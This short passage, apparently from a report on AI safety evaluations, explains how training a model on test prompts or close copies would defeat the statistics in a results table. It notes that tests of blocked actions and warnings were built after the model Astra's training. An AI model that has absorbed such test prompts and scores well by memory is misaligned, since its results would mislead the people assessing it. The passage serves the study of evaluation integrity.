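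A developer can also defeat every statistic in the table by training the model on the test prompts or close copies. Fresh prompts are the best protection. OpenAI built its tests of blocked actions and of warnings after Astra's training finished, so Astra could not have learned those particular prompts. The protection ends once the prompts, or detailed descriptions of them, enter a later model's training data.
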